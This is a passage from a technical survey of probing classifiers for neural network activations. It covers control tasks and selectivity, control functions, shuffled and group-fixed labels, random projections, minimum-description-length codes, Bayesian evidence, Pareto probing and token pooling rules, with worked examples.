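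Dropout, which sets a random share of the inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the part-of-speech MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1, although it raised the linear probe's from 26.0 to 29.8. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech selectivity but did help the dependency MLPs. Both methods likely fell short because they are meant to stop a probe from learning patterns that fail on new sentences, and memorised tags still work on new sentences that contain the same words.

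The two probes' errors suggest what the extra capacity does. The MLP was better at telling nouns from adjectives, but it often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up signs of a proper noun and signs of a plural separately and combined them into a tag. If so, the probe computed the tag itself, much as the MLP in the Othello study probably computed disc colours.

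### Choosing between layers

Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes score higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The linear probe was also more accurate on layer 1 (97.2%, compared with 96.6% on layer 2), but its selectivity was higher on layer 2 (31.4, compared with 26.0 on layer 1). The MLP showed the same pattern.

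Hewitt and Liang's proposed explanation is that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, because that layer is closer to the word vectors, and a probe can use word identity to guess the tag. On layer 2 the probe has less access to word identity, so it must rely more on what the network has computed from context.

The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Selectivity would also be higher on layer 2 if words were simply harder to identify from that layer, even if its information about parts of speech were no better. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* acknowledges that the result "merely reopens the question". The reversal also didn't occur with the bilinear dependency probe, for which layer 1 had higher accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and slightly higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

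Selectivity can still change which layers appear best in much newer models. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of ten language models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or pleasant people find them. They scored each probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation it explains. In the five encoder models, which read a text in both directions, 29.7% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the model by raw $R^2$, but only 7.4% were by selectivity. In the five decoder models, which read left to right, under 1% were in the last fifth by either measure.

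Their control shuffles the property values among the words, so nothing a probe learns from it carries over to new words. Always predicting the average would give an $R^2$ of 0, and a probe that fits noise scores below that. The shuffled scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01. Selectivity subtracts these negative scores from the raw scores, so here it is always higher than the raw score, and the increase is largest for layers where the probe overfits noise most. Some of the disagreement about late layers may therefore reflect how easily the probe overfits each layer and have little to do with word meaning.

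### Objections to the word-type control

A control built on word types detects only one shortcut, which is memorizing a tag for each word. A probe might also exploit a word's position in the sentence or the words next to it. Neither helps the probe predict random tags, so selectivity would stay high even if the probe relied on those cues.

The control detects memorisation only if the same words appear in training and test data. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to follow 12 properties through the training of two small language models. For the seven grammatical and semantic properties, training and test sentences share words, so a control probe can score well by memorising them. The other five properties are statistics about short token sequences, such as how often one token follows another.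 No sequence in their test set occurs in the training set, so memorising sequences doesn't help the control probe. A probe trained on the real statistics can still generalise, because the test sequences are made up of familiar tokens. Since memorising whole sequences can't raise the real score either, subtracting the control adds little.

A more basic objection comes from Pimentel and colleagues, who reject the contrast between extracting a property and learning to predict it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the contrast by using Pimentel and colleagues' own mathematics. For a label $T$ and an activation $R$, the earlier equations for information and probe loss combine to give

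$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

The loss can be low because the activations are informative, which makes $I(T;R)$ large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which reduces the last term, the distance between the probe's predicted probabilities and the true ones.

So the two causes are distinct in theory, but nobody can compute either term, and a probe's score does not separate them. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) follows Kunz and Kuhlmann in treating the distinction as a continuum. On that view, selectivity can help compare probes, but no value marks where a result starts to be about the network.

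### Control functions

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different control, which keeps the real labels and corrupts the activations. They call the corruption a control function, written $c$, and measure the information it destroys:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

If $c$ replaces every activation with noise, $G$ is all the information that the activations hold about the label. A milder corruption might replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context but keeps the word's identity. $G$ is then the information about the label that the context contributed. Experimenters estimate $G$ by training one probe on the corrupted activations and one on the originals, then subtracting the second loss from the first.

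Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. Measuring selectivity by loss instead of accuracy, with $C$ for the control label, gives

$$H_q(C \mid R) - H_q(T \mid R) = \big[H(C \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}_C\big] - \big[H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}_T\big]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_C$ and $\mathrm{KL}_T$ are the two probes' distances from the true probabilities. If the control labels are independent of the activations, then $H(C \mid R) = H(C)$, and the right-hand side becomes

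$$I(T;R) + \big[H(C) - H(T)\big] + \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T.$$

The bracket is a constant, so the difference in loss is an estimate of $I(T;R)$ whose error depends on how well each probe fits its task. The estimate of $G$ has an error of the same form.

The derivation doesn't cover the original control task, however, because word-type labels are not independent of the activations. An activation that identifies the word also determines the word's random tag, so $H(C \mid R)$ is zero and the difference becomes $\mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T - H(T \mid R)$. With two perfect probes, both KL terms would be zero and the difference would be zero or negative, so it can be positive only if a real probe fails to learn all the random tags. Word-type selectivity therefore measures how hard memorisation is for a given probe on given activations, which is what Hewitt and Liang wanted to know, but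 it does not estimate mutual information.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on over 10,000 probe settings, using activations from a multilingual version of BERT for English, French and Spanish. They report that the criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They judged agreement against the correlation between the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion, which was just as weak (0.06 to 0.18). Experimenters therefore can't assume that the two criteria would lead them to similar probes. Both criteria did support the same rough advice, including a small amount of weight decay and, without weight decay, a single hidden layer of about 40 units rather than a linear probe or a much larger MLP.

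### Shuffled labels for whole texts

Modern probes often predict a property of a whole text, such as whether an answer is deceptive. Unlike a word, which can recur thousands of times in a corpus, a text usually appears only once. Learning random labels for the training texts therefore doesn't help a probe predict the labels of different test texts, and even a probe of unlimited capacity would score at chance on this control task.

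Many recent studies shuffle labels and call the result a control task. Barez and colleagues define control tasks as assigning "random labels to inputs", without requiring anything to recur across examples. Hewitt and Liang, however, had explicitly distinguished control tasks from shuffled labels. Their control task assigns a random label to each word type, which leaves a strong pattern to learn, whereas labels drawn separately for each example leave none.

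Shuffled labels are still a useful check on the experiment. If they don't bring the score down to chance, something is wrong, such as an error in the scoring code or near-identical texts that share a label in both the training and test sets. In a typical case, *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probes 13 language models for a three-way label describing the evidence they have been given for an answer. The probes were 69% to 91% accurate with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled labels, almost exactly chance.

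A control score at chance doesn't show that the probe reads the intended property, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to every shortcut as well as to the property. For example, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) separates reasoning tasks from memorisation tasks with 99.75% accuracy using a single direction, while a probe with random labels gets 48.75%. The two groups of tasks also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, so the study limits its claim to the task groups it tested.

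Abdelwahab and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than their control allows. They trained linear probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in short texts. Randomising either the labels or the input tokens reduced accuracy to about 50%, and they conclude from this that the probes are not learning the concepts themselves. But a probe that had learned the concept from word cues would also have dropped to 50%. A probe on averaged layer-0 vectors, which carry no context, detected ambition with 87% accuracy, so word cues were available.

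*To See or To Please* (2026) uses random labels to address a different concern, that a probe might separate any two sets of activations. In models that read both images and text, a probe distinguished activations computed with the image from those computed without it with at least 99% accuracy. When the experimenters randomly split the activations computed with the image into two groups, the probe's accuracy was no higher than 53% at any layer of any model. This shows that the probe could not separate arbitrary groups of similar examples, but the 99% accuracy could still come from a trivial difference between inputs with and without an image, because both random groups contained only inputs with an image.

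### Random labels fixed per group

To make a control as strong as the original, an experimenter needs another feature that recurs across texts and that a probe might exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use the token's position. They had two language models reason step by step about questions from 25 tasks, then copied single activations from the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question directly. An activation counts as "recovering" if copying it makes the direct answer correct. Linear probes could predict which activations were recovering, but activations from earlier positions succeeded more often than those from later ones, so a probe might have been relying only on position.

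They trained two control probes for every task and layer. One control gives each position a random label and keeps it for all questions, just as the original control gives each word a tag. It tests whether a probe can recognise positions and memorise a label for each. The other control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Every position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed becomes random, so the control score shows how far the success rates alone can take a probe. These are the average AUROCs over the 25 tasks:

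| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random, fixed per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real, shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Position alone explains little of the result, since predicting from the success rate at each position gives an AUROC only about 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing. One exception to the averages is causal judgement, where the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.524 and did slightly worse than the control with fixed random labels. The experimenters also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, where the average AUROC was 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. Probes trained on labels shuffled within positions had AUROCs of only 0.518 and 0.507 on those tasks. Neither control accounts for other recurring features, such as whether the token is a number.

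*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related design for labels that change step by step through a sequence. It swaps whole series of labels between sequences, which preserves the order of the labels and their frequency at each position. On one task, tracking whether a count is odd or even, the real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, while the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%.

Assigning each group a fixed label tests memorisation only if the same groups appear in both training and test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of vision-language models, assigns each multiple-choice question a fixed random answer letter. Its probes' selectivity was above 25 points at one token position and below 10 at another. The study takes this as evidence that the answer is decodable at the former position and that the probe's capacity does not explain the result. But if each question supplies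 only one example, the probe never sees a held-out question during training, so it cannot have memorised that question's letter. The fixed letters then work like shuffled labels and give no information about the probe's capacity.

### Random projections

A random projection leaves the labels alone and compresses the activations. It multiplies each activation $h$ by a matrix $P$ of random numbers, which might reduce 4,096 coordinates to 64, and the experimenter trains a new probe on the result. For a linear probe this amounts to a limit on capacity, because

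$$w \cdot (Ph) = (P^\top w) \cdot h.$$

Every linear probe on the compressed activations is also a linear probe on the original activations, but its direction must lie in a random 64-dimensional subspace.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, probed five language models for factors that people weigh when assigning blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent the harm. They used shuffled labels and random projections as controls. Probes with shuffled labels scored near chance. Probes on random 64-dimensional projections of the activations generally did worse than probes on the full activations, so the full probes were using information that a small random projection does not preserve.

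The comparison does not show what that information is. The labels are still real, so any correlation between a label and the wording of a scenario remains after the projection, and the full probe may do better because it has more adjustable weights with which to fit such correlations. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third control that uses only the scenario's text. A small gap between the compressed and full probes would mean that the probe does not need thousands of adjustable weights.

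Abdelwahab and colleagues looked for this, but kept the directions along which activations vary most instead of choosing directions at random. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition was 78% accurate with 40 weights, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. The probe therefore kept most of its advantage over guessing with about 1% of the weights, so memorisation of individual texts is an unlikely explanation for that part of its accuracy.

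## Scores that count the effort of learning

Selectivity compares the accuracy of two trained probes, but it does not measure how many examples each probe needed or how complex it had to be. A property that is clearly laid out in the activations should take few examples and a simple probe to learn. Several scores therefore measure how well a probe performs together with the number of examples or the complexity it needed.

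### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) treat training a probe as a way to send data. Alice has a list of activations and a label for each one. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

Without a probe, Alice can encode each label in $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. This uniform code takes $n \log_2 K$ bits for $n$ labels. Suppose Alice and Bob share a probe that assigns each label a probability. They can then agree on shorter codewords for more likely labels, and the best such code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label with probability $p$. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, one with probability 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. The total over all labels is the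 probe's cross-entropy loss in bits.

But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so Alice must convey it too. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary tags takes many more bits to convey than one that follows a simple rule. The description length, or codelength, is the number of bits needed to convey the labels and the probe together.

### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends the probe, because Bob can train an identical one himself:

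1. They agree on a probe design, a training procedure and a random seed, and cut the list into blocks ending at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$.
2. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels that Bob now has.
4. Alice encodes the next block with that probe's probabilities, and Bob decodes it with his copy.
5. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels.

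If $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the codelength is

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where $x_j$ is the activation for example $j$ and $y_j$ is its label. The inner sum is the cost of one block. Each probe encodes only labels that it did not train on, so memorising a label saves bits only if what the probe memorised comes up again.

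Suppose 16 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks that end after the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th labels. Probe A reads one layer and gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after training on just two examples. Probe B reads another layer and improves more slowly.

| Labels sent | Training examples | Probe A: probability and cost | Probe B: probability and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | uniform, 2.00 bits | uniform, 2.00 bits |
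| 3–4 | 2 | 0.9, 0.30 bits | 0.6, 1.47 bits |
| 5–8 | 4 | 0.9, 0.61 bits | 0.7, 2.06 bits |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.9, 1.22 bits | 0.9, 1.22 bits |
| Total | | 4.13 bits | 6.75 bits |

Every probability in the table is above 0.5, so both probes get all 14 labels right and accuracy cannot distinguish them at any stage. But their codelengths differ. Dividing the 16 bits of the uniform code by each probe's total codelength gives a compression of 3.9 for A and 2.4 for B.

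The online codelength approximates the area under a curve that plots loss against the number of training examples. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits this area in two. The part below the final loss is the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob had the final probe from the start, here $16 \times 0.152 = 2.43$ bits for both probes. The rest, 1.70 bits for A and 4.32 for B, is the description length of the probe. The paper also explains why blocks usually grow exponentially: loss tends to fall in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so most of the change happens early. Voita and Titov end their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time, so computing one codelength requires training ten probes.

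### The variational code

The variational code does include a price for sending the probe. Alice and Bob agree on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the probe's weights, before they see any labels. Training then produces a second distribution, $\beta$, that describes which weights work well, and the codelength is

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid x_j)}\right]$$

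The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, and the second is the average number needed to send the labels when the weights $w$ are drawn from $\beta$. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions can be sent with little precision, so it takes few bits.

Voita and Titov's version also removes unneeded units during training. Their probe for ELMo's first contextual layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training reduced these to 55 and 35 units when the probe predicted real part-of-speech tags, and to 272 and 260 on the control task, which gives every word a fixed random tag.

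### Real and random tags on ELMo

Voita and Titov used Hewitt and Liang's data and control task. Each cell below gives the result for real tags, then control tags. Codelengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online codelength | Variational codelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

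On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real tags and the random control tags differ by 5.6 points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control tags than on the real ones, yet the control tags still take more bits. The probe can learn the control tags, but it needs many examples to do so.

Part of this gap is built into the control task. Nothing predicts a new word's random tag, so learning each new tag takes a lot of effort whatever the network has learned. A new word's real tag is often predictable, because words of the same class share patterns.

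Codelength also doesn't settle the earlier question of which layer represents parts of speech better, because the answer still depends on whether we subtract the control. The real tags have a shorter codelength on layer 1, where accuracy is also higher, while Hewitt and Liang's selectivity was higher on layer 2. Subtracting codelengths, as selectivity subtracts accuracies, also favours layer 2, where the control tags take 602 kilobits more than the real tags, compared with 419 more on layer 1.

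### Does codelength remove the search for settings?

Voita and Titov say that codelength, unlike selectivity, needs no search for good probe settings. Their appendix repeats the experiment with ten probes, which have one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. These are the ranges for layer 1:

| Measure | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 97.5–97.8 | 82.0–92.7 |
| Online codelength (kilobits) | 87–96 | 477–790 |
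| Variational codelength (kilobits) | 82–85 | 468–648 |

The order of the codelengths is very stable across probes. The real tags had shorter codelengths than the control tags on every layer with every probe, even though eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the control tags on layer 0. With every probe, the real tags also had shorter codelengths on layer 1 than on layer 2, with online codelengths of 87 to 96 on layer 1 and 107 to 116 on layer 2.

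Accuracy also favoured layer 1 in all ten settings, but it was sensitive to the random seed. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reversed the order. The layers' codelengths stayed well apart across five seeds.

The sizes of the codelengths are much less stable than their order. Across the settings, the longest online codelength for the control tags was two-thirds greater than the shortest, and the control tags' codelength ranged from 5.4 to 8.8 times that of the real tags. Experimenters would still have to choose a probe to say how much harder the random tags are. All ten settings used MLPs with the same optimiser and no dropout, so the results support the claim for rankings across similar MLPs, but they don't show that a linear probe or a different training procedure would give the same ranking.

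A second experiment compared the trained ELMo with a copy whose contextual layers had random weights, on seven tasks. The online and variational codes mostly agreed, but the exceptions matter when scores are close. For naming the type of an entity, such as a place, layer 1 scored better with the variational code (27 kilobits against 30), while layer 2 scored better with the online code (26 against 27). For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, layer 2 of the random network even scored slightly better than layer 2 of the trained one with the variational code (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the trained network scored better with the online code (55 against 65). Voita and Titov find the general agreement surprising, because in earlier work on images, variational codes had compressed much worse than online ones.

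### Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, start from the question of which probe suits which activations. They score each pairing by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that the probe would have produced the correct labels with weights drawn at random from its prior:

$$p(T \mid R, P) = \int p(T \mid R, w)\, p(w \mid P)\, dw$$

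Here $T$ stands for all the labels, $R$ for the activations, $w$ for the probe's weights, and $P$ for the probe's design together with its prior.

A small example shows why this penalises needless capacity. Four yes-or-no labels can form 16 patterns. Suppose that, with random weights, a flexible probe produces all 16 equally often, while a rigid probe produces only four, also equally often. If the correct pattern is one of those four, the evidence is 1/4 for the rigid probe and 1/16 for the flexible one. If it is any other pattern, the rigid probe's evidence is zero, so the flexible probe scores higher.

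Evidence is closely related to description length. By the rules of probability,

$$-\log_2 p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_{1:i},\, y_{1:i-1})$$

The right-hand side is an online code whose blocks each contain one label. Each prediction averages over all possible weights, and those that fit the earlier labels better count more. Higher evidence therefore means a shorter code.

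For each set of activations, Immer and colleagues search a family of probes with zero, one or two hidden layers and different strengths of weight decay, and keep the highest evidence. The integral cannot be computed exactly for these probes, so they use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the function being integrated with a bell-shaped one centred on the best weights.

On 28 language tasks, random vectors never scored higher than trained activations. The best probe differed between tasks and between sets of activations. For tasks about single words or pairs of words, it usually had at least one hidden layer, except on random vectors. Immer and colleagues conclude that a comparison with one fixed probe can mislead, because the probe may suit one set of activations better than another. With a free choice of probe, multilingual BERT scored highest on grammatical case in every language tested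 except Turkish. The context-free fastText vectors scored higher on tense. They also scored highest on every word-level task in Turkish, perhaps because fastText builds them from pieces of words and Turkish words are long chains of such pieces.

When a linear probe on BERT was trained to predict German parts of speech with too little weight decay, it too fitted its training data much better than its test data, and its evidence score fell.

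The evidence evaluates a probe and a set of activations together. If activations score well only with a two-layer probe, the score doesn't show which part of the computation the network has already done, as in the Othello experiments. The chosen probe design can also be a poor guide to how a property is encoded. On two sentence-level tasks, the search always picked a linear probe, but the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors. Immer and colleagues suspect that those probes mostly ignored the activations and predicted the most common answer, since a linear probe is the simplest probe that can do this.

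### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A codelength combines a probe's complexity and accuracy into a single score in bits, with the trade-off between them fixed in advance. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measure the two separately. They train many probes on the same activations, plot each probe's complexity against its accuracy, and discard any probe for which another is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes form the Pareto frontier.

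Suppose three probes have complexities 1, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 80%, 90% and 89%. The third is not on the frontier, because the second is both simpler and more accurate. To get a single score, Pimentel and colleagues measure the area under the frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. If complexity runs from 0 to 4, the area is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.6$, or 0.65 after dividing by the range of 4.

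They keep both axes because either one alone gives absurd results. Scoring on accuracy alone ends up measuring what the sentence contains, as the earlier argument about mutual information showed. If only simplicity counts, the best representation is a one-hot code, which gives each word in the vocabulary its own coordinate and contains nothing else. It does well because a word's identity is a very good clue to its tag. A lookup table that returns each word's most common tag was 86% accurate in English and 72% in Marathi.

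Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads, and by the nuclear norm, a related measure of the matrix's overall size. For MLPs, they shuffled the labels and recorded how accurately the probe fitted them on its own training set. A probe with enough capacity can memorise the shuffled labels, so this training accuracy indicates capacity, whereas accuracy on new texts would not.

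The choice of measure can change the result. These are the hypervolumes for parts of speech in Finnish:

| Complexity measure | BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Rank | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Fit to shuffled labels | 0.71 | 0.71 |

fastText scores better than BERT under the nuclear norm, BERT scores better under rank, and the two tie under the third measure. The nuclear norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues had to cut the axis off at 400 to compute an area. They advise against reporting the area without the curve.

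The task made a larger difference than the measure. When the probe had to work out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, and shuffled labels were used to measure complexity, BERT led fastText by 0.57 to 0.40 in English and by 0.51 to 0.38 in Finnish. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that simple tagging tasks hide most of what context adds, whichever score is used.

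Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues turned this approach into a software toolkit, Probe-Ably, which plots accuracy and selectivity against probe complexity (*Does My Representation Capture X?*, 2021). They trust a difference between two sets of activations more if it persists across the whole range of complexity. They also advise comparing activations with the same number of coordinates, because a probe trained on fewer coordinates may reach its best accuracy at a lower complexity and so look better than it is.

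### Dataset size can reverse a ranking

Codelength adds up a probe's losses from the first example to the last, so early performance still counts after the probe has improved, which can be an advantage. In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and always used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 images, classifiers given all three colours were about as accurate on held-out images as classifiers given only red. But the three-colour classifiers had accumulated hundreds of nats of extra loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits) in roughly the first 2,000 examples, while learning to ignore the other digits. Codelength therefore strongly favoured the red-only classifiers.

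Early losses can also mislead. Compare probe B from the worked example with a probe C that gives the right label a probability of 0.8 in every block after the first. After 16 labels, C has the shorter code, at 6.51 bits to B's 6.75. If Alice sends 16 more labels and neither probe changes, the ranking reverses even though the activations are the same, with B's total at 9.18 bits and C's at 11.66.

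Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, make this objection with a more extreme case that compares two representations. The first is a copy of the label, flipped at random in some examples. A probe can use it immediately, but its accuracy can't exceed the copy's. The second is a string of $d$ bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is odd. With few examples this looks like noise, but an algorithm that solves linear equations can find the hidden positions from a little more than $d$ examples and then predict the label without error. Both accuracy and codelength rank the noisy copy higher on small datasets and the bit string higher on large ones.

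The same reversal occurred on ELMo. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest codelength for parts of speech, at 885 nats against 1,009 for layer 1. With 474,838 words, layer 1's was much shorter, at 52,649 nats against 92,403 for layer 0. Layer 1 had the lower loss on held-out words at both sizes, though only narrowly at the smaller one (0.74 against 0.75). Held-out loss therefore ranked the layers more consistently on this task. On handwritten digits, the top-ranked option changed under both measures as the data grew.

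Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ in place of the dataset size. Their surplus description length counts only the loss above the target:

$$\mathrm{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \big[L(i) - \varepsilon\big]_+$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. They also propose a simpler measure, the number of examples that the probe needs to reach the target. At a target loss of 0.1, a probe on layer 1 needed about 238,000 words, a probe on layer 2 needed about 475,000, and a probe on layer 0 had not got there by the end of the data. With only 461 words, none reached the target, so the method reports a lower bound and declares no winner.

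This improves on a codelength, which always ranks one representation first, but the ranking can change with the choice of target $\varepsilon$. In the example with the noisy copy, the copy ranks higher under a loose target but cannot meet a strict one. Whitney and colleagues suggest basing the target on the needs of the application or on the loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

Bayesian evidence depends on dataset size in the same way, because it is also a sum of prediction scores starting with the first example. A Pareto frontier describes probes trained on one amount of data, so it can also change with more data.

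### Blocks, priors and probe families

The block schedule affects the length of an online code because the first block takes the same number of bits whatever the activations contain. If the first block in the worked example ended at label 4 instead of label 2, A would take 5.82 bits and B 7.27. The gap between them would shrink from 2.62 bits to 1.45, because the coarser schedule skips a stage at which they differed.

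The training procedure also affects the codelength, especially in the small early blocks. A probe trained on a handful of examples is often overconfident, and if it gives the correct label a probability of 0.01 on a few examples, those examples add far more to the codelength than guessing would have. Bornschein and colleagues correct the classifier's confidence using data it was not trained on. They also compare retraining from scratch for each block with updating one network continuously while it revisits old examples. On image datasets, the continuous method usually gave shorter codes for the same amount of computation. Their codelengths were also much shorter than those published earlier for the same images and labels, so codelengths are comparable only if the training procedures match.

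The prior plays a similar part in the variational code and in Bayesian evidence. Pimentel and colleagues object that an experimenter can always "hack" the prior so that a favoured probe counts as simple. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026), a paper about choosing between scientific simulators, makes the same point about evidence in general: the prior implicitly defines the complexity that evidence penalises, and that definition may not suit the task. Immer and colleagues reduce the problem by searching over the strength of weight decay, which sets the width of the prior. They say their method, unlike Pareto probing, does not depend on a complexity measure, but the shape of the prior and the list of designs still act as one.

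All of these scores depend on the choice of probe family. On the earlier XOR activations, the best logistic regression assigns every label a probability of 50%, so its online code never gets below one bit per label, however many labels Alice sends. An MLP that learns the rule can encode the later blocks in almost no bits. Codelength, like usable information, describes activations relative to a kind of learner, so a reported codelength has to specify the learner, the training procedure and the amount of data.

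### Use in recent work

Recent papers still use the online code. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to features of speech sounds in models that inflect words, and describes compression as "a strictly relative metric". *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender information. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the code with random control labels to probe Chronos, a time-series forecasting model, and trains the probe with Bornschein and colleagues' continuous method. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses the code to test explanations that mark which parts of a text a model relied on.

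Papers define compression in opposite ways, so readers have to check whether a higher or lower score is better. The gender study divides the online codelength by the uniform codelength, so a lower score is better. Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the online one, as in the worked example above, so a higher score is better.

Most probe studies of current large language models report accuracy or AUROC instead. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicts whether Qwen3-4B will solve a programming task from its activation at the last token of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.881. None of the nonlinear models Di Cicco tried did better than the linear probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues come closer to a complexity score by plotting a Llama-3-8B probe's accuracy against its number of weights, but they don't report an area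 or a codelength.

Small datasets are probably one reason. Di Cicco had 444 tasks, so on Voita and Titov's schedule the first block would hold less than one task and the first five together would hold about seven. Another reason is likely that people building a monitor need to know its error rates on new data, and a probe that needed many training examples works just as well once trained as one that needed few.

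The idea behind the online code has also moved from probes to fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on a new task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model already had or teaches it a new one. They take the online codelength of the training labels and subtract what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model:

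$$\mathrm{EDL} = L^{\text{online}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

The difference estimates how much the model learned that carries over to new examples. Voita and Titov split their online code in a similar way, but they subtract the final probe's loss on all the data it was trained on. The two methods can give very different results when a probe memorises its data. If every example has its own random label and the probe memorises them all, its training loss falls to almost nothing, and Voita and Titov's method attributes nearly the whole codelength to the probe. Donoway and colleagues get a value near zero, because nothing the model memorised helps with a new example. They also point out that an online code depends on the order of the examples, so a fair comparison needs to use the same order throughout or average over several orders.

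## Where the probe reads and how it combines tokens

A part-of-speech probe reads one activation per word, but a probe for a whole text could read the activation of any token at any layer. The experimenter decides which activations the probe reads and how to combine them into one score. Changing either decision can turn a failed probe into a successful one, even when the network stays the same.

### Pooling rules

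Suppose a linear probe gives token $t$ the score $s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$ in a text of $T$ tokens. A pooling rule combines these scores into a single score $S$ for the text. The three simplest rules take the last score, the average and the maximum:

$$S_{\text{last}} = s_T, \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = \max_t s_t$$

The last token is a natural choice in a left-to-right model because only its activation can reflect the whole text. The usual reason for reading more tokens is that an activation holds only a compressed and filtered version of what came before it (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026).

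Rolling-window pooling averages the scores in every stretch of $m$ neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average:

$$S_{\text{roll}} = \max_{t \ge m} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} s_j$$

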